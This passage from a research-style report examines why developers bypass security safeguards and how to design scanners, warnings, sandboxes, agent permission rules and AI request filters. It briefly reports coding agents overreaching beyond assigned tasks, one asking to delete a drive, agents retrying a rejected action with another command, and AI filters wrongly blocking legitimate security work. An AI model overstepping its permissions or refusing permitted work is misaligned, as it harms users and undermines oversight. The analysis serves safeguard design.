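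| Many repositories are personal or inactive | Cost limits how much volunteers use agents | Sample projects with company contributors | Private company work stays hidden |
| Active projects do some of their work outside GitHub | Over 40% of projects with signs of an agent show none in their commits | Look for several kinds of sign | Some developers remove them all |
| Revised pull requests may show only the final commits | The result is public, but the prompt usually isn't | Study tasks that users assigned through public issues | Most tasks start in private |
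| GitHub can show a merged pull request as unmerged | Agents open pull requests at different stages | Analyze each agent separately | Differences in who uses each agent remain |

The problem in the last row can reverse a ranking. In October 2025, developers had merged 86.6% of Codex's pull requests and 63.2% of those from GitHub Copilot's agent. But Codex users tend to revise the work privately before opening a pull request, while Copilot opens a draft and revises it in public. Excluding drafts, developers had merged 93.1% of Copilot's pull requests.

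Agents change so quickly that signs that a project used a particular agent can become unreliable within months. A file called `AGENTS.md` once indicated that a project used Codex, but many agents now read it. Robbes and colleagues maintain a shared list of signs with the dates when each was valid, and recommend repeating studies regularly. The list helps only while people keep it current. Many agents let users choose between models without recording the choice, so a researcher often can't tell whether a new model or a new safeguard changed the agent's behavior. Settings files sometimes name a model, but this doesn't prove that the agent used it.

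Their settings files also list which actions an agent may take without asking, so they are one of the few public sources on exemptions from permission prompts. They are incomplete, because a developer with a strict public file may have disabled every prompt in their personal settings.

### Records that only companies can see

As developers move from forums to AI assistants, the record of their trouble moves into company databases. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that only OpenAI can learn from people's conversations with ChatGPT. Codex keeps a detailed log of its prompts and actions and links to it from pull requests, but outsiders can't open the link.

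The design of a reporting system can also unintentionally limit access. When curl moved its private reports to GitHub in February 2026, the maintainers found they could not publish invalid reports or label them as AI slop for future research. They returned to HackerOne within about a month, partly for these reasons. Projects that stay with GitHub's system may have received just as much slop, but outsiders cannot count it.

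If vendors published the number of users and blocks, along with checks on a random sample of blocks, outsiders would have most of the figures for the reporting formula, though they would have to trust the vendor's judgment about which blocks were wrong. Researchers can also ask developers to install software that records each prompt and block, which some agents already allow. These records would cover people who never complain, including those who quietly disable a safeguard. But the developers who agree would know they were being watched, and a company with confidential code is unlikely to let its staff take part.

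## When does a workaround show that the safeguard is at fault?

Even a complete record of who bypassed a safeguard would not show whether the safeguard was a bad one. That takes an argument, which usually goes like this:

1. Many developers bypass the safeguard.
2. They do so because it costs more than it is worth.
3. Therefore the safeguard should change.

But developers also bypass safeguards for reasons other than cost, and a safeguard that isn't worth the trouble to them may protect somebody else.

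### How many bypass it, and why?

In *Why secret detection tools are not enough*, Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues (2022) studied a year of usage logs from a large software company. A tool there scanned code before developers added it to shared repositories, and blocked it if it seemed to contain a *secret*, such as a password or access key. Developers could remove the secret, abandon the change or bypass the warning, and they bypassed 51.4% of warnings.

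Among developers who received at least one warning, 20% were responsible for 85% of the bypasses, so the bypasses are weak evidence of widespread rejection. Some of these developers may have worked with files that constantly set off the tool.

The researchers also surveyed developers who had bypassed a warning in the previous week, and 113 of 451 replied. Fifty (44%) said the flagged text was not a secret. Another seven (6%) said the tool had blocked them for something that was already in the code. Rahman and colleagues count both groups as false positives, for a total of 50%, but a secret that was already in the code can still be real. Forty-one respondents (36%) admitted that the secret was real, and 16 of those did not plan to remove it. Their reasons included deadlines and a belief that the risk was low.

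Some developers probably bypass correct warnings because removing the secret takes more work. Those who removed a secret needed 6.6 attempts on average to get their code accepted, compared with 2.6 for those who used a one-time bypass, although a few extreme cases affect these averages.

Other bypasses have little to do with how burdensome the safeguard is. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analyzed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company. They list three causes of non-compliance: people don't know about the risk or the rule, complying is too burdensome, or complying is impossible. One employee described a new team member who waited about four months for access to the systems and used colleagues' logins in the meantime. The access controls may have been fine, and the company could have solved the problem by granting access faster.

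### The case for the user

In 1999, Adams and Sasse published *Users Are Not the Enemy*, an influential defense of people who break password rules. In *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, Sasse recalls that the paper grew out of a study of the rising cost of password resets at BT, the British telecoms company. Staff could not cope with the workload the rules created, so they got around them. They also didn't understand the threats.

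Inglesant and Sasse, in *The True Cost of Unusable Password Policies* (2010), cite the article for its argument that most users care about security and take risks because the demands on them are unmanageable. Herley, in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), instead cites it for users' low motivation and poor understanding of threats. People can care about security and still misjudge a threat, in which case their workaround is weak evidence that the safeguard isn't worth the trouble it causes.

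Herley's own argument is that users are right to reject most security advice. Advice is worth following only if

ΔCost < Δp × H

where ΔCost is the effort it takes, Δp is how much it reduces the chance of becoming a victim, and H is the harm to a victim. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours cleaning up. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, so advice that takes more than about one second a day wastes more time than the attack does. Herley estimates that phishing costs the average user 2.22 minutes a year in cleanup time. Checking web addresses for one minute a day would take 365 minutes. He leaves out stolen money because US banks generally refund it.

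Herley applies the same reasoning to certificate warnings. He found no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm, and concludes that practically all of them are false positives. But he observes that phishing sites rarely use certificates, because attackers would rather go without one than risk a warning. If the check deters attackers from impersonating a site more convincingly, a count of correct warnings misses that benefit. Herley accepts that certificates are still necessary.

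A certificate warning did reveal an attack in August 2011, when a user in Iran called Alibo posted on a Gmail help forum that Chrome had shown a warning at login. According to SC Media's *Iran may be behind yet another SSL certificate spoof*, DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, had issued a fake certificate for Google. Van Brouwershaven (2011) forwarded the thread to a mailing list at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Mozilla treated it as urgent. Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) says that Chrome protected its users by detecting the fake certificate.

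Alibo's post began like any other question about a certificate error, and someone who assumed that all such warnings are false would have told Alibo to ignore the warning. A single case hardly changes the proportion of false warnings, but the harm to someone whose government may be reading their email is much greater than ten hours of cleaning up.

Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, tested whether people weigh costs and benefits this way. They gave online workers a simulated bank account holding up to $5 and told them the chance that it would be "hacked". The workers could turn on two-factor authentication, which meant entering a code from a text message at each login. The researchers valued the extra time at $4.97 an hour and calculated whether the protection was worth it.

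Only 48% of participants made the better choice in the first round, and 58% did in the second. In the first round, 67% of those at the lowest risk turned the protection on, though it was never worth the time for them, and 37% of those at the highest risk went without it when it was always worth using. People also tended to repeat their first choice, so a repeated bypass may be partly habit. The stakes were small, and the calculation left out drawbacks other than time, such as reluctance to share a phone number. Still, the results are a reason not to treat each bypass as a careful judgment of the protection's value.

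The burden that drives someone to work around a safeguard may also come from other tasks. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two companies and concluded that people have a limited willingness to comply, which organizations should manage like a financial budget. Sasse adds that the perceived burden accumulates across tasks. A developer who has spent half an hour logging in to different systems may then skip a quick and useful code check. Removing the check would do little to reduce the burden that led the developer to skip it. Seventeen interviews can suggest this explanation, but they can't show how much burden people will accept or how often they reach their limit.

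### Who bears the loss?

Disabling an app's certificate check can be a reasonable choice for the developer, who may lose very little, even though it puts the app's users at risk.

Suppose a freelance developer loses 12 minutes a week to a safeguard, or 10 hours over a 50-week year. At $60 an hour, that costs $600. Disabling the safeguard would raise the yearly chance of a serious incident by 1 percentage point. An incident would cost $200,000, of which the developer would bear 5%.

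The safeguard therefore prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × $200,000 = $2,000 a year, of which the developer would bear $100. Disabling it saves the developer $600 and adds $100 of expected loss, for a gain of $500. Other people lose $1,900, so the overall result is $1,400 worse.

The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change | Yearly cost of complying | Expected loss prevented | Developer's share | Result |
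|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600 | $2,000 | $100 | Disabling helps the developer and hurts others more |
| The developer bears half the loss | $600 | $2,000 | $1,000 | Disabling is a bad deal for the developer too |
| An incident costs only $10,000 | $600 | $100 | $5 | The safeguard costs more than it prevents |
| Complying takes 1 minute a week | $50 | $2,000 | $100 | Complying is worthwhile even for the developer alone |
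| Complying takes 2 hours a week | $6,000 | $2,000 | $100 | The safeguard costs more than it prevents |

A participant in *Secure Software Engineering in the Financial Services* (2021) said that developers at his company often spend about two hours of a 40-hour week, or 5%, on false positives, though his estimate covered automated security tools in general.

A bypass benefits the developer but does more harm than good overall when

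s × Δp × L < C < Δp × L

Here C is the cost of complying, L is the total loss from an incident, Δp is the reduction in its probability, and s is the developer's share of the loss. In the example, the range of costs is $100 to $2,000. As the developer's share shrinks, this range widens and a bypass reveals less about whether the safeguard is worthwhile. By this reasoning, complaints about AI cybersecurity filters are especially weak evidence, because those filters mainly protect people other than the user.

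Δp, the increase in the chance of an incident when the safeguard is disabled, is usually the least certain number. If it is below 0.3 percentage points, the safeguard costs more than the losses it prevents, but forum posts can't show whether it is that low. The calculation also counts a dollar lost by an app's user as equal to a dollar saved by its developer. Someone could reasonably give the user's loss more weight, since the user never agreed to the risk.

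Even a safeguard that is worth keeping may need to change. Cutting the time it takes from 12 minutes a week to one would save the developer $550 a year without exposing anyone else, whereas removing it would leave people $1,400 worse off overall. Another option is to change who bears the consequences of a risky choice. Liu, Wang and Camp, in *Mitigating Inadvertent Insider Threats with Incentives*, propose giving employees a "risk budget" and incentives to stay within the level of risk their organization accepts.

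### Friction on purpose

Some safeguards are supposed to slow people down. Herley writes that a Firefox 3 user had to click through two pages of warnings to get past a certificate error, then fetch and view the certificate before adding an exception. GitHub blocks code that contains a recognizable secret and may require developers to give a reason before they continue. An organization can also require a reviewer's approval. Defra, the UK's environment department, describes this requirement for its own code in *Resolving GitHub security alerts*.

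The delay comes just before an action that is hard to undo. Once a secret is in a shared repository, anyone with access can copy it. Rahman and colleagues explain that a complete repair then requires deleting the secret from the project's history, invalidating it and replacing it. If a developer complains that the bypass takes too many steps, the safeguard may be working as intended.

A deliberate delay is worthwhile only if it changes some decisions and is rare enough that people still pay attention. The tool in Rahman's study probably changed decisions, because developers removed the flagged text or abandoned the change after 48.6% of warnings, though some of that text may have been harmless.

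The time lost to a safeguard depends heavily on how often it appears. If a developer sees a 10-second pause before permanently deleting data 20 times a year, it takes 200 seconds in total, and preventing one eight-hour loss every 144 years would justify it. If the same pause appears 100 times a day for 250 working days, it takes about 69 hours a year and would have to prevent nearly nine such losses annually. At that frequency, approval fatigue would probably also make it less effective.

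### How to judge a single trace

Five questions help to separate a bad safeguard from a risky bypass:

- **Was the blocked action harmless?** If so, the safeguard made a mistake, though an occasional mistake may be an acceptable price for catching real dangers.
- **Was the bypass confined to testing?** What matters is what an attacker could reach, since a test system may contain real customer data.
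- **Did a safe alternative exist, and was it documented?** A developer can't be expected to use an option that doesn't work or that nobody has explained.
- **Did the developer know the risk?** If not, a clearer warning might have been enough.
- **Was protection restored?** A bypass for one afternoon is very different from an exclusion that stays in place for years.

The questions about harmlessness and alternatives say the most about the safeguard. The others mainly help to judge how dangerous the bypass was.

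Consider three invented posts:

> **Post A:** The secret scanner is blocking my push because of a made-up password in a unit test. I marked the line as test data, as the docs describe, but that didn't help, so I bypassed the warning this once. Is there a proper fix?

> **Post B:** The secret scanner blocked my push. It flagged the password for our test database, which is a copy of the live one. I know I could use the key vault, but we ship tonight, so I bypassed the warning this once. Is there a proper fix?

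> **Post C:** The secret scanner blocked my push because it flagged the password for our billing server. I tried the key vault, but the server can only read passwords from a file in the repository, so I bypassed the warning this once. We change the password every week. Is there a proper fix?

| Question | Post A | Post B | Post C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless? | Yes | No | No |
| Confined to testing? | Yes | In name only, if the copy includes customer data | No |
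| Safe alternative? | Documented, but it failed | Available, and the developer knew about it | None that works with this server |
| Risk known? | No real secret at risk | Unclear | Apparently |
| Protection restored? | Yes, for the next push | The scanner is still on, but the password is exposed | Only partly |

In post A, the safeguard is at fault. The scanner flagged something harmless, and the documented way to create an exemption didn't work.

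Post B is not good evidence against the scanner, which correctly detected a real password. The developer took a known shortcut to meet a deadline, and the people at risk are probably the customers whose data is in the copy. Besides moving the password to the vault next week, the team would have to replace it, because the old one would still be in the project's history.

The scanner is right in post C as well, but the developer has no safe way to comply. The team should fix or replace the billing server rather than relax the scanner. Changing the password every week is the kind of improvised protection that Kirlappos and colleagues call "shadow security". It helps against someone with an old copy of the repository, but anyone who can read the current file has the current password. Kirlappos and colleagues found that such measures often fail to manage the risk adequately, even when employees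 are trying to be careful.

A keyword search would return all three posts, and a study whose only label was "asks how to bypass a secret scanner" would count them as three complaints against the tool. Real posts often lack these details, so a codebook also needs a "cannot tell" label.

Researchers can fill some of the gaps by asking developers soon after a bypass. Rahman and colleagues limited their survey to the previous seven days because people might forget their reasons, and made it anonymous because some had worried about being blamed. GitHub's form collects a reason immediately, but it gives developers an incentive to choose the wrong one. If they select "false positive" or "used in tests", GitHub closes the alert and sends no notification for it. If they admit the secret is real and promise to fix it later, the alert stays open and GitHub notifies the repository's administrators.

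## What should designers of safeguards do differently?

A safeguard worth keeping can still create unnecessary friction for its users. Proposals for reducing that friction include safer defaults, clearer error messages, fewer false alarms, narrower exemptions and better-timed prompts. Researchers have tested some of these, mostly in small experiments, while others rest on argument or on one company's experience.

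### Safe defaults and task-level interfaces

Developers often disable a protection because the correct setup has several steps and nobody has explained them. Green and Smith, in *Developers are Not the Enemy!* (2016), put much of the blame on security libraries that only experts can use correctly. They propose ten principles, which the paper's online summary, *Usable Crypto APIs*, briefly explains.

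Green and Smith recommend that defaults be safe and unambiguous. The default encryption mode in PyCrypto, a Python cryptography library, is insecure in a way that isn't obvious. It turns identical blocks of text into identical output, which reveals patterns. Incorrect use should also cause a visible error, but libcurl accepted "true" without one for an option that needed a 2. Green and Smith also recommend a testing mode, such as Android's debug mode for certificates, because developers reasonably want to test their software without full protection.

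With a task-level interface, developers specify what they want to do and the software chooses the settings. Kafader and Ghafari (2021) built one called *FluentCrypto* for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside the browser. With the standard library, a developer who wants to encrypt text has to choose an algorithm, derive a key using a random value called a salt, and supply an unpredictable starting value. Kafader and Ghafari give a seven-line program that gets all three wrong. With FluentCrypto, the developer specifies the task and supplies the text, and the library takes the remaining settings from a list that experts maintain. If the developer chooses a setting that isn't on the list, the library stops with an error message. It can check the length of a key that the developer supplies, but not how the developer made it.

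Eight professional developers tried three tasks with both libraries. All of them wrote secure code with FluentCrypto, and the less experienced ones finished much faster. This is promising but weak evidence. If 30% of all developers would make a mistake with FluentCrypto, there would still be about a 6% chance that none in a group of eight would.

Simple interfaces can also leave out things people need. *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!* (Fischer, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by Acar and colleagues that compared several cryptography libraries. The simplified libraries led to more secure code but fewer working programs. Some of these libraries didn't support the developers' tasks, so the developers went back to Stack Overflow for examples. Designers should therefore find out which tasks people need before hiding options, and forum questions are a good place to look.

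These principles have had less testing than their popularity suggests. Patnaik and colleagues found that researchers had empirically validated less than a quarter of the 883 recommendations in their review. Only three of the 13 papers specifically about designing security APIs were in the validated group. The review also traced Green and Smith's advice through earlier work by Bloch and by Gutmann to a book on software design patterns and a 1975 paper on computer security by Saltzer and Schroeder. A recommendation can therefore appear in many papers because they share a source, even if nobody has tested it. Safe defaults have stronger evidence behind them than most recommendations, since Acar's experiment found that they affected the security of the code.

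### Error messages that offer a safe fix

An error message that only reports a problem leaves the developer to search for a solution, and the first one they find may be a bypass. In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (2018), Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues tested an alternative by modifying PyCrypto to print a warning whenever a program used a weak algorithm or setting. The warning gave the file and line, described the risk and included secure code to use instead. It also explained how to silence it and linked to further reading.

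The researchers asked Python developers to write code for two short tasks: creating and storing an encryption key, and encrypting some text. The results cover 53 people, about half of whom had the modified library. That library produced 11 warnings, and developers made the code secure in eight of those cases (73%). In the control group, 22 pieces of code would have triggered a warning, and developers fixed only one.

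A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 73% is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 94%. Five other developers saw a warning and left before finishing. Counting them as failures would lower the rate to 8 of 16, still far above 1 of 22. The participants were unpaid volunteers who responded to a forum post or to one of more than 38,000 emails, so they were probably more motivated than most developers.

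The experiment can't show how much the suggested code helped, because the control group got no warning at all. In three of the eight successful cases, developers used the suggestion unchanged. In the other five, they chose a different secure mode, and two of those developers seemed to have had trouble getting the suggested code to run. Designers should test a suggested fix where people will paste it. They should also check how many mistakes the warning covers, because in the group with the modified library, only 11 of 22 insecure pieces of code triggered a warning.

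The best evidence on certificate errors comes from *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (Ukrop, Kraus and Matyas, 2020), in which 75 people at an IT conference investigated five server certificates, four of them flawed, and rated how much they trusted each connection. Forty-four saw the standard messages from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The other 31 saw reworded messages, each with a link to a page that explained the problem and its risks and suggested what to do next. The new messages improved people's understanding and their judgments of trust. However, participants only had to rate the connections, and someone with a deadline and a broken program might still search for a way to turn the check off.

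Gorski, Acar and colleagues asked 25 professional developers in focus groups what a console warning should contain (*Listen to Developers!*, 2020). According to Kafader and Ghafari, the developers wanted a clear title, the location of the code and a message that fits the situation. These preferences don't show which warnings work best.

Fischer, Xiao and colleagues tried to reach developers before they copied any code. Their modified version of Stack Overflow put a warning on insecure encryption examples and linked to similar secure ones. It showed a reminder when people copied insecure code, and it ranked posts with only secure code higher in search results. In a user study, developers who saw these nudges wrote significantly more secure code for two common encryption tasks, and their programs worked equally well. The researchers didn't compare designs, so it isn't clear which nudges mattered.

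They also found a similar secure example for 99.37% of the insecure ones, so a warning about encryption code can nearly always point to secure code that does the same job. Certificate errors are harder, because the secure fix may require changing a server that the developer doesn't control. Few developers now ask questions on Stack Overflow, so nudges like these would reach more people in a code editor or an AI assistant, but they would need to be tested again there.

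### A limit on false alarms

False alarms waste time and give developers a reason to ignore the next warning. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google limits them in its code analysis tools. A check that comments on code during review must have an "effective false positive" rate below 10%, and a check that stops a program from compiling should produce no effective false positives.

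Google counts a warning as an effective false positive if the developer sees it and takes no positive action. A correct warning can therefore count against a check if nobody understands it, and a mistaken warning doesn't count against it if someone improves the code as a result. Developers can click "Not useful" beside a warning, and Google can turn off a check that gets too many of these clicks. The team that adds a new check fixes existing violations before the check can block anyone, so developers aren't held up by problems in old code.

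Google developed these rules through experience, after earlier attempts such as a separate dashboard of warnings failed. It hasn't shown in a controlled experiment that 10% is the right limit. The definition also works best when the developer who ignores a warning bears most of the consequences.

Gorski and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, writing that their warnings have no false positives because an insecure choice is insecure even when the developer has a good reason for it, such as compatibility with an old system. By Google's definition, the three warnings that didn't lead to secure code might all be false positives, a rate of 27%. The modified library warns about every use of MD5, even in a program that only uses it to detect accidentally damaged files, and that useless warning isn't a false positive under the definition Gorski and colleagues use. Under Google's, a correct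 warning about a real password would be a false positive if developers ignored it, though the people whose data is at risk would still need the protection.

Developers bypassed about half of the warnings from the secret scanner that Rahman and colleagues studied, far more than the 10% that Google's test allows. The researchers' survey suggests that only about half of those bypasses involved a false positive, which would make about a quarter of all warnings false positives. That would still exceed the 10% limit, but better detection would prevent only about half of the bypasses. To reduce the rest, the company would have to make it easier to remove a real secret.

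A team that uses Google's measure for a safeguard should also have someone judge whether the warnings in a random sample are correct. If people ignore correct warnings, the team should improve the message or the fix before it considers turning the check off.

### Exemptions that are narrow and temporary

Developers who need one exception often find only a switch that turns off the whole safeguard. A better exemption would cover a single case, record a reason and a responsible person, and end on a set date. For the developer behind the company firewall, it might cover one package server for 30 days, with a note that the company's certificate is missing from Python's list of trusted certificates.

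The best evidence for making exemptions expire automatically is Android's debug mode, which ends at release and appears to have succeeded. Expiry dates and required reasons for exemptions are mostly proposals, made because exemptions otherwise last a long time.

Expiry also creates work. In the SigmaHQ collection, 1,381 of the exclusions that researchers followed were still in force in April 2026. Reviewing each one every year would mean about 27 reviews a week, which would take four and a half hours a week at ten minutes each. Many of the exclusions are probably correct, so reviewers would renew most of them and might start to do so without checking them. An exemption that lapses without notice could also break a working system, and people would then ask for the longest period available.

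A tool can find and remove silencing comments that no longer silence anything, like those in Hu and colleagues' Python projects, without anyone having to judge a risk. People could then concentrate on exemptions that still hide a warning, starting with the broadest. Forms that ask for a reason also need careful design, because the honest answer on GitHub's form can create more work. Checking a random sample of "false positive" answers would reduce the incentive to give that answer falsely.

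### Sandboxes, reviewers and rules for coding agents

A sandbox replaces many permission prompts with one decision about where the agent may work. OpenAI's sample of Codex actions is good evidence that this works, because most of the actions needed no approval inside the sandbox. The evidence that sandboxes prevent harm is less direct and comes mainly from the July 2026 deletions.

A sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed described an agent that asked to delete the computer's C drive even though it was working in a confined environment. That developer relies on backups and Git, which stores earlier versions of files, to recover from mistakes. Three others said they pay less attention to prompts in a controlled environment. Paying less attention is sensible if the boundary holds and the work inside it is easy to restore, so a sandbox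 should come with automatic backups. Adding one folder to the sandbox should also be easier than turning the sandbox off, which is what the user who lost 240 GB did.

Users can also write rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with two other designs. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls "overreach", went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

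One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, an AI model had already reviewed the actions. It allowed eight and passed ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own rules |
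|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, people who used their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. They saw fewer prompts than people who were asked to approve every action, but didn't reliably save time.

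The rules did little because people chose "ask" in 114 of 140 cases. That put off the decision until the assistant made its request, and people then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Users had approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. In the private information category, "never" would have blocked two unwanted actions and no necessary ones, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it.

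It isn't clear why this group approved more requests. Yan added participants to it after the random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them. "Overreach" here also includes work that nobody requested, which isn't always harmful. Among participants who saw a request to call the airport and confirm the flight, everyone with their own rules approved it, as did 88% of those asked to approve each action. Many of them may have liked the idea. No real money or private data was at stake.

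In the automated review result, the model referred every case of overreach to the user, but users approved 46% of them. This is worrying because a reviewer that catches a dangerous action may not stop it if it then asks a tired user to decide. Codex's reviewer, by contrast, can deny an action itself.

Yan's findings may not carry over to developers, whose rules often allow too much rather than too little. But in Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22% of developers refused blanket permission and preferred to decide each time. A rule editor could help both groups by showing which recent actions a rule would have allowed, blocked or sent to the user for approval.

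Plain-language rules also need software that can apply them correctly. Yan had an AI model sort tools into categories from their descriptions. In a simulation, a "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools it shouldn't have. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan concludes that the sorting isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own, which is a good reason to keep a sandbox underneath.

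### When to ask

Designers can also reduce interruptions by checking with users at better moments. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied agents that carry out a long task and show the user only the final result. If the agent makes a mistake early, the user has to find it and wait while the agent redoes everything that followed. Checking every step avoids this but takes a lot of time. Zhou and colleagues built a model that chooses checkpoints to minimize the expected total time, based on how often each step succeeds and how long it takes to check a step, find a mistake and redo the work.

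In a simplified example of the tradeoff, an agent takes ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success. Confirming the work at a checkpoint takes 10 seconds, inspecting one step takes 5 seconds and redoing one takes 20. Only the first mistake matters. With a checkpoint after step five, a mistake in the first half no longer means redoing the second half, which saves 100 seconds. If the first mistake comes in the second half, the user doesn't have to inspect the first five steps, which saves 25 seconds.

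expected saving = 0.41 × 100 + 0.24 × 25 − 10 ≈ 37 seconds

The first mistake has a 0.41 chance of falling in the first half and a 0.24 chance of falling in the second. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, both chances drop to about 0.05, and the checkpoint wastes about 4 seconds. Checkpoints that are well spaced for today's agent may therefore be too frequent for a more accurate one.

Zhou and colleagues tested their model with 48 people who supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. Checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Six of each person's seven tasks contained a mistake, so the saving would be smaller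 with a more reliable agent. The study had no group that approved every step, so it can't show that checkpoints are better than permission prompts.

The model accounts only for time and assumes that the agent can redo a bad step, but nobody can undo the deletion of a folder that has no backup. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. For coding agents, this points to a prompt before any irreversible action and occasional checkpoints for the rest. Checkpoints might also catch an agent that has ignored an instruction while staying within its permissions.

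Yan also suggests learning from users' answers. After a user repeatedly approves messages to the same person, the system could offer a rule for that recipient. This conflicts with Salerno and colleagues' warning about treating repeated approvals as a preference. A rule limited to one recipient would do less damage than a broader one if the user accepted it without thinking, but nobody has tested whether people consider such offers more carefully than ordinary prompts. Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach. Otherwise the agent may try to reach the same result with a different command.

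### Request filters that users can question

Someone whose request is blocked needs to know that a filter blocked it and what to do next. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5's hidden restrictions visible after researchers objected, but there is little evidence on how well different notices work. A useful notice would name the safeguard and the general category of concern, show whether a different model had answered, and include a reference number. Such a notice would have settled much of the argument on Cursor's forum.

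Attackers may probe a visible filter, which is a good reason not to reveal the exact phrase that triggered a block, but they learn very little from the word "cybersecurity".

A reference number would also let users appeal without publishing their code, because the vendor could look up the conversation. Appeals need to be faster than applications for verified access, which can take several days. A slower, more capable model could review the request and the user's explanation, then pass hard cases to a person. Attackers would lie in their explanations, so vendors would have to limit the number of attempts and watch for patterns across an account.

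Vendors should publish error rates too, and the choice of rate matters. Suppose a vendor receives 1 million requests, of which 20,000 are legitimate security work. Its filter blocks 2,000 requests, and 1,200 of those are legitimate security work. The vendor could then truthfully report any of these figures:

- 60% of blocks are wrong.
- The filter blocks 6% of legitimate security work.
- The filter wrongly blocks 0.12% of all requests.

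The 6% figure is the most useful to a security professional, while the 0.12% figure makes the filter look almost perfect. The vendor has to estimate these rates from random samples rather than appeals, because people who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case. The vendor should also report how many dangerous requests get through, since a filter that blocks nothing would have no false positives.

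### How a team can use its own tracker

A team that maintains a safeguard can keep better records of the complaints it already receives and use them to find out whether a change helped. It can start with a "safety friction" label for any report of a safeguard getting in the way of legitimate work, including failed installations and requests for fewer prompts. Maintainers should apply the label themselves, because someone reporting a broken build may not know that a safeguard caused it. The label shouldn't imply that the safeguard was wrong. Maintainers can judge that separately, and more easily if the report form asks what the person was trying to do, what message they saw and what they did instead.

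The team also needs a denominator, such as the number of sessions in which the safeguard was active. Projects that don't collect usage data can use downloads as a rough substitute, although automated builds inflate those. Suppose a tool had 10,000 sessions and 30 friction reports in the month before a change, then 15,000 sessions and 27 reports in the month after. The number of reports fell by only 10%, but the rate fell from 3.0 to 1.8 per 1,000 sessions, or 40%. With counts this small, the drop could still be chance. If the reports are independent, an approximate 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is:

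ratio × exp(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

Here a and b are the two report counts. The ratio is 0.6, with an interval of about 0.36 to 1.01, so the team should collect another month of data before claiming an improvement.

Friction reports can also fall because people have turned the safeguard off. After each change, the team should check how many sessions run without the safeguard and how many new exemptions people have created. It should also rerun the same harmless and dangerous actions in a test environment, adding every confirmed false alarm to the harmless ones. If friction reports fall but more of the dangerous actions get through, the change has reduced friction by weakening the safeguard.
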